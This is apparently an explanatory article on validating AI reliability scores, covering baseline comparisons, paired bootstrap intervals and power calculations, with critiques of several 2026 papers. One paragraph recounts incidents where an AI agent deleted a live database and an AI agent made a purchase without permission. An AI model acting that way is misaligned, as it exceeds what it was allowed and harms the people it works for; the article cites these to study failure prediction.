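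Both documents cap the retention ratio at 1, which biases the average downwards even when the perturbation has no effect. For an agent with 50% accuracy and two independent samples of 100 tasks each, the average with no effect (the null value) is about 0.95. With 26 tasks per sample, it is about 0.90.

The bias is smaller in the Princeton study because the researchers ran the same tasks repeatedly in both conditions. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each τ-bench task, five runs of each would give a null value of about 0.95. If it always solved the same half of the tasks, there would be no random variation and the null value would be 1. The published scores for reworded instructions range from 0.76 to 0.96, so chance could explain the smallest losses but not the largest.

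Even if all three robustness measures had a null value of 0.95, the overall score would fall by only 0.017. This drop is too small to affect the main finding, but neighbouring agents in the table often differ by 0.01 or less.

### The legal-compliance score

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, October 2026) describes a system that judges whether a text complies with Canadian, Quebec and international law. A language model scores each text from 0 (a grave violation) to 1 (full compliance), and the system flags any text that scores 0.80 or lower. The researchers tested it on 15 short texts, of which five complied with the law and ten did not.

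They combined four results into one number:

S = 0.40 × F1 + 0.25 × (1 − 5 × variation) + 0.20 × retrieval + 0.15 × range agreement

F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are real violations with the share of real violations that the system flags. Variation is the standard deviation of the scores when the system judges the same text five times, averaged over three of the texts. Retrieval is the share of passages containing a relevant keyword, among those found by searching the legal documents. Range agreement is the share of texts whose score falls within the range the researchers had chosen for that text.

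The system classified all 15 texts correctly, and its scores varied by 0.03. Retrieval and range agreement were also perfect, so the total is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.96, which agrees with the published 0.962.

This looks less impressive next to a system that gives every text a score of 0 without reading it. That system flags all ten violations and all five compliant texts, for an F1 of 0.80. Its output never varies, so it gets the maximum stability score. A score of 0 lies within the chosen range for ten of the 15 texts. The retrieval score stays at 1 because it tests the search index separately from the judgments. The total is 0.32 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.87.

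The retrieval term has little to do with the decisions the composite is supposed to assess. The model receives the same short summary of the legal documents for every text it judges, rather than passages retrieved for that text. The keywords, such as the French word for "law", are also so general that most passages contain one.

Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call the composite a convenience for comparing runs and "not a validated measure". They report its components next to it and fixed the weights before seeing the results. They also point out that a perfect result on 15 texts is compatible with a true accuracy of only 80%, and that most of the violations were blatant. A language model wrote the texts, and the researchers labelled them without an independent annotator. They included no borderline cases, where a compliance checker would be most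 useful.

### What would validate a reliability score

Correct arithmetic shows only that a number follows from its formula. If the score describes a lasting property of a model, it should also stay about the same with new questions, new paraphrases and a new set of runs. The bootstrap used by Salla and colleagues tests part of this, but it cannot show how the score would change with other paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton repeated their runs, but for each benchmark they used only one scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its steps. They warn that other scaffolds could lead to quite different results. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, and note that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

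A score should also agree with other measures of the same property, but the Princeton University results on this are mixed. Princeton reports that an agent that is reliable on one benchmark may struggle on the other, so a single overall figure may describe a combination of agent and task more than the agent itself. Errors in the answer key also affect scores, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers compared all 50 τ-bench tasks with the 26 correct ones, predictability was better on the correct set for almost every agent.

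A review of the preprint on PREreview raises further doubts about what the components measure, because the phrasing of a prompt can influence an agent's stated confidence and the safety ratings depend on a judge model whose own reliability is uncertain. Another concern in the review is that the measures may be correlated, in which case the overall score would count the same property twice. In the tracker's figures, consistency and predictability overlap moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.45, while the overlap with accuracy is much larger.

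Rabanser and colleagues defend using models' self-reported confidence as the only method available to ordinary users of commercial models, who cannot see internal probabilities. They accept that their choice of measures and weights is subjective and advise users to adapt it. For example, a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would score well on consistency but be of little use.

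They also reply to the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a perfect agent, but current agents are far from perfect. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails.

The most demanding test is whether a reliability score predicts later failures better than accuracy does. None of the three papers runs it. Rabanser and colleagues come closest, in an appendix that looks back at three well-known failures. An agent from Replit deleted a live database, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without permission, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. For each case, they name measures that could have given a warning, such as whether the chatbot gave different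 users the same answer. They conclude that developers could have found all three problems before release.

This account is plausible but weak evidence, because the researchers did not measure any of the three systems and chose the cases knowing how they had ended. With twelve measures available, at least one will seem relevant to almost any failure. The exercise does not show how often the same measures would have indicated a problem in a system that later worked well.

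A proper test would work as follows:

1. Researchers calculate the accuracy and reliability scores of a group of agents and fix the formula.
2. They record how often each agent fails in later use, or on new tasks that resemble it. The people who identify the failures do not know the scores.
3. They predict the failure rates from accuracy alone, and then from accuracy and reliability together.
4. The score has proved useful if adding it makes the predictions clearly better for agents that were not used to fit them.

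The test would need many more agents than the Princeton study has. Accuracy and reliability rank its 15 agents in nearly the same order, so reliability can add little information beyond accuracy. Comparisons between agents with almost equal accuracy are the most informative, but those agents have similar reliability scores. Three agents with accuracies between 79.0% and 80.0% have overall reliability scores of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. Two with about 50% accuracy score 0.77 and 0.80, and two with about 28% score 0.72 and 0.76. The test would have to determine whether differences this small reflect real differences in how often the agents fail.

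The individual measures may add more information than the overall score, though some of it is already in the ordinary results. An agent's consistency on a task depends only on its success rate on that task, so it adds information only when a report gives a single accuracy figure for the whole benchmark instead of a success rate for each task. Sensitivity to rewording does add information, because repeating the original instruction any number of times would not reveal it.

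## Baselines and confidence intervals needed to show a gain

Developers who change a model usually recalculate an existing composite score and report how much it rose. Suppose a paper claims that its method raises the composite from 0.75 to 0.76 on a test of 500 questions, each asked in an original and a reworded form. The composite is the average of accuracy and agreement, where agreement is the share of questions for which the model gets both forms right or both wrong. Greater stability could explain the 0.01 rise, but so could several other changes.

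### Five comparisons for one claim

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The untreated model on the same questions, with the same prompt style and settings | The questions were easier or the prompt was better |
| Clean accuracy alone | The model became more accurate, and agreement rose as a result |
| A system that always gives the same answer | The score rewards stability that requires no knowledge |
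| Identical questions sent twice | The model's answers became less random, but no less sensitive to wording |
| A simple method with the same computing cost | Almost any use of the extra computing would have helped as much |

Higher accuracy alone can produce a small gain in the composite score. If all questions are equally hard and wording has no effect, a composite of 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy of 80.9%, and 0.76 to 81.8%. Nine more correct answers out of 1,000 would therefore produce the claimed gain without any change in sensitivity to wording.

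A system that always gives the same answer shows how much of a score a model can get without reading the input. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on comparing pairs of radiology reports. In 200 pairs, the second report contained an error that could affect treatment, and in the other 200 it differed only in harmless ways. The composite is the average of the accuracies on the two halves. A system that called every difference significant would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, for a composite of 50. Qwen3-8B scored 96.5% and 8.0%, for a composite of 52.3 with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.3, which is barely distinguishable from the constant-answer score.

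A test that no system can pass also fails to distinguish good systems from bad ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore set an accuracy threshold in advance and required the best judge on each task to exceed it.

Repeating identical questions matters if the new method changes how the software chooses answers. For example, switching from random sampling to greedy decoding makes answers more repeatable, which usually also raises agreement between answers to differently worded questions. Users might welcome the higher agreement, but it would not show that the model handles rewording better.

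Majority voting is a good test of whether the extra computing explains the gain. If the new method calls the model five times per question, the untreated model should also get five calls, one for each of five paraphrases, with the most common answer used as its final answer. A model that is right 80% of the time, independently for each wording, would be right 94% of the time by majority vote. Real models improve less because they repeat the same errors across wordings. To measure the stability of the voting system, researchers have to run it on a second set of five paraphrases and compare the two majority answers.

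A fair test of a method that changes training gives the baseline the same amount of training. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam), Sadrieh (2026) compared models trained on one template per dataset with models trained on several. A template is a fixed instruction with a gap for each example. The models with several templates saw each example several times and so took more training steps. Sadrieh chose not to match the amount of compute, but reports that longer training brought no gain in initial tests.

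### Separate data for tuning and testing

Suppose a developer tries ten settings of a method, none of which has any effect, and reports the one with the highest score on the 500 test questions. If each measured gain has an independent standard error of 0.018, the best setting will appear to raise the composite by about 0.028 on average, almost three times the claimed gain. The developer can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another.

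Information about the test can also enter through the training data. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 study the 400 test pairs and describe what makes each type of error significant or harmless. They then used these descriptions to generate 4,000 training pairs. They prohibited the model from reusing or paraphrasing the test examples, but the training pairs were still based on distinctions drawn from the test set. Their trained system's accuracies of 78.5% and 70.5% on the two halves may therefore be inflated. The older scoring methods they compared it with had a similar advantage, because the researchers also used the test pairs to choose each method's cut-off.

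A test needs new perturbations as well as new questions, because a model can learn to ignore the particular perturbations it saw in training. Sadrieh tested PPCL, an existing method that penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between templates. On Llama3.2-1B, with new examples but tasks and templates from the training data, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between templates was 0.024 after PPCL, compared with 0.032 after ordinary training on several templates. PPCL had no advantage on new tasks with new templates, where the divergence was 0.088, compared with 0.084 after ordinary training.

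Zheng and colleagues trained models to give the same answer when the options change places, so that each option gets a new position and a new letter. On PreferenceBench, where a model chooses the better of two replies, the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the same choice for 87.2% of pairs after this change. It made the same choice for 62.8% when only the letters changed and for 66.9% when only the positions changed. The paper gives no results on these last two tests for the model without this training, so they don't show how much the training helped when only the letters or only the positions changed.

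### The paired cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap described earlier estimates the uncertainty of one system's score. A comparison of two systems needs a paired version, in which both systems always face the same resampled questions:

1. For each question, the researcher stores the answers of both systems to every variant and every repeat.
2. The computer draws 500 questions with replacement, as in the ordinary bootstrap. Each question brings all its stored answers from both systems.
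3. The computer recalculates every component for both systems on this new set, such as clean accuracy, agreement and calibration error.
4. It recalculates any values used for normalisation and then both composites.
5. It subtracts the untreated system's composite from the treated system's and keeps only the difference.
6. After 10,000 rounds, the range of the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval for the gain.

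The bootstrap should repeat the normalisation for each resample because the reference values are often estimates too. If the composite divides each calibration error by the largest error of any model, resampling the questions changes that largest error, so recomputing the score requires the answers of all the models in the comparison. Salla and colleagues bootstrapped their Composite Reliability Score but reported only how much each model's own score varied, which does not give the uncertainty of a difference between two models.

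One system can be reliably better than another even if their separate confidence intervals overlap. Many papers print only these separate intervals, and readers often take overlap to mean that the systems are equally good. Suppose system A answers 375 of 500 questions correctly and system B answers 395 of the same 500. Their 95% intervals, 71.2% to 78.8% and 75.4% to 82.6%, overlap. Whether B is reliably better depends on how many questions one system answered correctly and the other did not.

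| Questions B gained | Questions B lost | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 4 points | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| 70 | 50 | 4 points | −0.3 to 8.3 |

Both rows have the same two accuracies and the same separate intervals, but the interval for the difference excludes zero only in the first row. In that row, the systems mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so question difficulty largely cancels out. Separate intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two systems' standard errors.

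The radiology results include a real example of misleading overlap between confidence intervals. On the single-prompt version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.8 ± 3.2 and LingShu-32B, a medical model, scored 81.8 ± 3.3. These intervals overlap slightly, but treating the two results as independent gives an interval for the difference of about 1.4 to 10.6 points, which excludes zero. A paired calculation would narrow that interval if the models tend to fail on the same reports.

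Lu and colleagues also bold a score of 77.8 as the best among the older scoring methods, ahead of 77.5. On 400 pairs of reports, the difference is one pair.

### How wordings and repeats add to the uncertainty

Suppose a researcher tests both systems on *n* questions, puts every question into the same *t* templates and repeats each combination *r* times. The variance of the measured difference between the systems is then approximately:

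variance = V_item / n + V_template / t + V_interaction / (n × t) + V_repeat / (n × t × r)

The standard error is the square root of this total. The terms have the following meanings:

- V_item is how much the gain varies from question to question.
- V_template is how much the average gain varies from template to template.
- V_interaction is the variation that belongs to particular combinations, such as a template that helps the new system on only some questions.
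- V_repeat is the variation between identical requests.

Adding questions reduces every term except V_template / t. If the gain varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with one template has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many questions it includes. With ten templates, the minimum falls to 3 / √10, or about 0.95 points. Only variation in the gain matters, so a template that lowers both systems' scores by the same amount has no effect on the difference.

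The template term disappears if the claim is only about the templates tested. A company that will always use the same instruction has no reason to allow for others, but a claim of robustness to wording in general has to account for variation between templates. A bootstrap that resamples only questions leaves out this uncertainty. Resampling templates as well would include it, but this works poorly with only three or four templates.

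Paraphrasing each question separately reduces the problem, as it does for model rankings, but the effects of wording may not average out completely if one language model wrote all the paraphrases in the same style.

Sadrieh's results suggest that much of the variation between templates depends on the particular combination of template and example. Sadrieh measured the gap between each example's scores under its best and worst templates, then averaged these gaps. The gap between the best and worst templates for the whole dataset was 54% smaller on average, because the best template differed from example to example. The reduction was more than 70% on WiC, a test of word meanings, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates worked badly for almost every example.

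These percentages explain why a change of template can alter many individual answers without changing the average much. However, they are not shares of the variance in the formula. Choosing the best and worst of up to 15 templates for each example also widens the first gap, and adding templates widens it further.

### How many questions a gain of 0.01 requires

Suppose the difference between the two systems' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.40. For plain accuracy, this would mean about 16% of the questions switch between right and wrong from one system to the other. With 500 questions, the standard error is 0.40 / √500, or 0.018, and the 95% interval is about ±0.035. A measured gain of 0.01 therefore has an interval from −0.025 to 0.045.

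Power is the probability that a test will find a difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The number of questions needed to detect a gain of 0.01 is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.40² / 0.01² ≈ 12,500

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% target. The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect for a test of a given size.

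| Questions | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±0.035 | 0.050 |
| 2,000 | ±0.018 | 0.025 |
| 12,500 | ±0.007 | 0.010 |

Detecting half the difference takes four times as many questions. The number needed also grows with the square of the standard deviation, so if the standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.40, about 3,100 questions would be enough to detect a gain of 0.01. A researcher can estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot test before choosing the size of the main test.

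If the true gain is 0.01, a test with 500 questions has only about a 9% chance of producing a significant result. Any significant gain must be at least 0.035, three and a half times the true value, so small tests that reach significance exaggerate the effect.

The calculation also assumes that the limited number of questions is the only source of uncertainty. With a template standard deviation of 3 points, a researcher would need about 71 templates to detect a one-point gain with 80% power, even with unlimited questions.

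Comparisons between models with similar scores can also depend on which kinds of questions a benchmark contains. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used existing results on five benchmarks to find questions on which a model family, such as Llama or Qwen, did better or worse than its general ability predicted. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences and weighted them to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. To avoid choosing questions that suited the models under test, they selected them using models from one group of owners and scored models from another.

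The overall rankings hardly changed, with Kendall's tau between 0.90 and 0.95. But among pairs of models from different families that were originally within one point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. When the researchers kept a random half of the questions with the same mix, 11% to 25% swapped. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third swapped in both cases.

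The extra swaps come from deliberately selected questions, so an ordinary benchmark revision would probably cause fewer. They are also between models from different families, while the claim about the composite compares two versions of one model. Zheng and Yang also checked pairs within the same family. On those four benchmarks, the share of close pairs that swapped order was still about ten percentage points higher with the selected questions than with random halves.

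### Many tests and few questions

Testing one method on several models, benchmarks and measures creates many chances to find a gain by accident. With 20 independent tests and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false gain is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to meet a 0.25% threshold, which requires many more questions. Researchers can avoid some of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the composite score on one benchmark, and treating the other results as exploratory.

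In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends using paired differences, calculating standard errors that treat related questions (such as several about the same passage) as a group, and doing power calculations before the experiment. According to Miller, grouped standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that treat all questions as independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the same logic when they grouped their judges by vendor.

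Bowyer and colleagues warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) that textbook confidence intervals are too narrow for small benchmarks. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can fail badly with few questions, especially when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, while an exact calculation gives 83% to 100%.

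The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because every resample of 20 correct answers also contains 20 correct answers. Bowyer and colleagues recommend methods designed for small samples, including Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible accuracies and update it with the results.

An exact sign test is a simple way to compare the accuracy of two systems on the same questions. It uses only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong, and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each system were equally likely to win. If the new system gains eight questions and loses two, the p-value is 0.11. If it gains six and loses none, the p-value is 0.03. With fewer than six changed questions, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05.

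### A training method tested with a paired bootstrap

Sadrieh's thesis tests a new way to make models less sensitive to templates. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each model parameter. When the same examples appear in several templates, ordinary training averages the gradients across templates. Sadrieh found that at least two templates gave gradients with opposite directions for 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, and that averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

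The main new method, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients differently:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values to decide whether the adjustment should be positive or negative.
3. It averages only the values that have the chosen sign.

A variant called Prompt-DARE removes a random 20% of the values instead of the smallest and enlarges the rest to compensate.

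Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks and templates. The average score is Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order. The stability measure is the variance of an example's score across templates, averaged over the examples the model can solve in at least one template. Without this restriction, a model that always fails would look stable. However, the restriction also means that two models may be judged on different examples, since they may not solve the same ones.

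The table compares Prompt-TIES with two simpler methods. "Plain averaging" uses the same batches of examples and templates as Prompt-TIES but with ordinary gradients. "Shuffled" mixes all examples and templates at random.

| Model | Score, shuffled | Score, plain averaging | Score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, shuffled | Variance, plain averaging | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
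| Llama3.2-1B | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.548 | 0.547 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.599 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

To test these differences, Sadrieh used a paired bootstrap with 9,999 rounds. Each round resampled the examples within every dataset, calculated the difference between two trained models and averaged it over the datasets. Sadrieh used one-sided tests to compare the top-ranked method with each of the nine others, and a Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The correction covered only the nine comparisons for one measure on one model. The full analysis contains 144 comparisons, across four models and four measures (average score, best template, worst template and variance).

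The reduction in variance on the two small models passed this test. The average score showed no matching gain, and on Llama3.2-1B the simple shuffled method scored 2.2 points higher than Prompt-TIES. A composite could hide this drop in accuracy, because an equally weighted average of the score and 1 minus the variance would rise from 0.704 to 0.717.

The advantage disappeared on the larger models. PPCL had the lowest variance on Llama3.1-8B, and a model trained on a single template had the lowest on Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA was the cause. LoRA trains small added components and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Both large models were trained with LoRA and both small ones had full training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size.

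The gain also depends heavily on the scoring method. Sadrieh rescored the models by taking the possible answer to which each gave the highest probability. Under this scoring, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance by 11% on Llama3.2-1B and 2% on Qwen3-0.6B compared with plain averaging. Sadrieh argues that this scoring hides instability in the text the models would write, and that the results are too close to the maximum to reveal differences. But the variance for Llama3.2-1B was higher under this scoring than under Rouge-L, and the average accuracy of both small models was only about 50%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

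On new examples from the training tasks, Prompt-TIES and plain averaging had almost the same average score on Llama3.2-1B (0.679 and 0.678) and the same divergence between output probabilities across templates (0.026). Yet the variance was half as large for Prompt-TIES (0.015) as for plain averaging (0.030). Answers could become more consistent without a change in the average divergence, but a difference this large would be surprising. Sadrieh published the code and the trained models, so other researchers can check this.

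The bootstrap covers only part of the uncertainty. The 11 test datasets contain 18,016 examples, but the average weights each dataset equally, and three have between 56 and 104 examples each. If the variance of scores is the same in every dataset, those three account for about 80% of the average's variance from sampling examples. The average is then only as precise as one based on about 2,600 equally weighted examples.

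Sadrieh did not resample templates or repeat the training with different random seeds. The choice of a single training template changed the variance on Llama3.2-1B from 0.103 to 0.149, a difference almost as large as the gain from Prompt-TIES. Both new methods reduced the variance on both small models, which is reassuring, but several training runs of each method would show how much of the gain is repeatable.

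### A training method tested without intervals

Zheng and colleagues addressed a narrower problem, the tendency to choose an option because of its letter or position. They adapted GRPO, a training technique that has a model produce several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Their version, PA-GRPO, compares answers across different orders of the same options. It uses five orders for questions with four options and both orders for pairs, with eight answers to each order.

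An answer gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, plus another +1 if it agrees with the answers given under the other orders and −1 if it does not. Apart from small adjustments for length and format, a wrong answer that agrees with the others and a correct answer that doesn't both total 0. The reward is a composite of accuracy and stability with the same weakness as an equally weighted average. The researchers tried giving agreement half or twice as much weight and found that equal weights gave the best balance.

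Across three models and seven benchmarks, PA-GRPO beat the best of the other methods in 53 of 63 comparisons. It won 14 of 21 on accuracy, 19 of 21 on consistency and 20 of 21 on consistent accuracy. This is evidence that the method helps, but the comparisons are not independent because all three measures come from the same answers. Many of the gains are also small, and the largest on Qwen3-32B is 1.9 points.

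The paper reports no confidence intervals, standard deviations or significance tests. It describes the results as averages over three training runs with different random seeds. Averaging would reduce the effect of one lucky run, but readers can't tell how large that effect is without the spread between runs.

The figures for TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU, do not look like averages over three runs. Consistent accuracy on a single run must be a whole percentage, while an average over three runs would usually end in .3 or .7. All nine results for trained models in the main comparison are whole numbers. This could happen if the three runs always gave the same total, but it is unlikely if they varied.

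One hundred questions are too few to establish such small differences. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, consistent accuracy was 75% with PA-GRPO and 73% with ordinary GRPO. If these results come from single runs, an exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.5 even in the most favourable case, where PA-GRPO gained two questions and lost none.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main comparison with the untreated model doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the untreated model answers directly while the trained model reasons step by step. The paper also reports the other combinations of training and answering method. The figures below show how often the model made the same choice in both orders on MT-Bench.

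| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| PA-GRPO | 85.5% | 88.0% |

The main results show a rise from 25.2% to 88.0%, or 62.8 points. With step-by-step reasoning in both cases, the rise is 19.8 points. With direct answers in both, it is 60.3 points, so the training appears to help users who want short answers much more than those who already ask the model to reason.

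Ordinary GRPO reached 80.6% on this test with the same training budget, so the new parts of the method account for 7.4 points. Zheng and colleagues could compute a confidence interval for that gain from the stored answers of both trained models alone, using the paired bootstrap to resample the MT-Bench comparisons while keeping both orders of each comparison together. Reporting the three training runs separately would show how much the gain varies between them.
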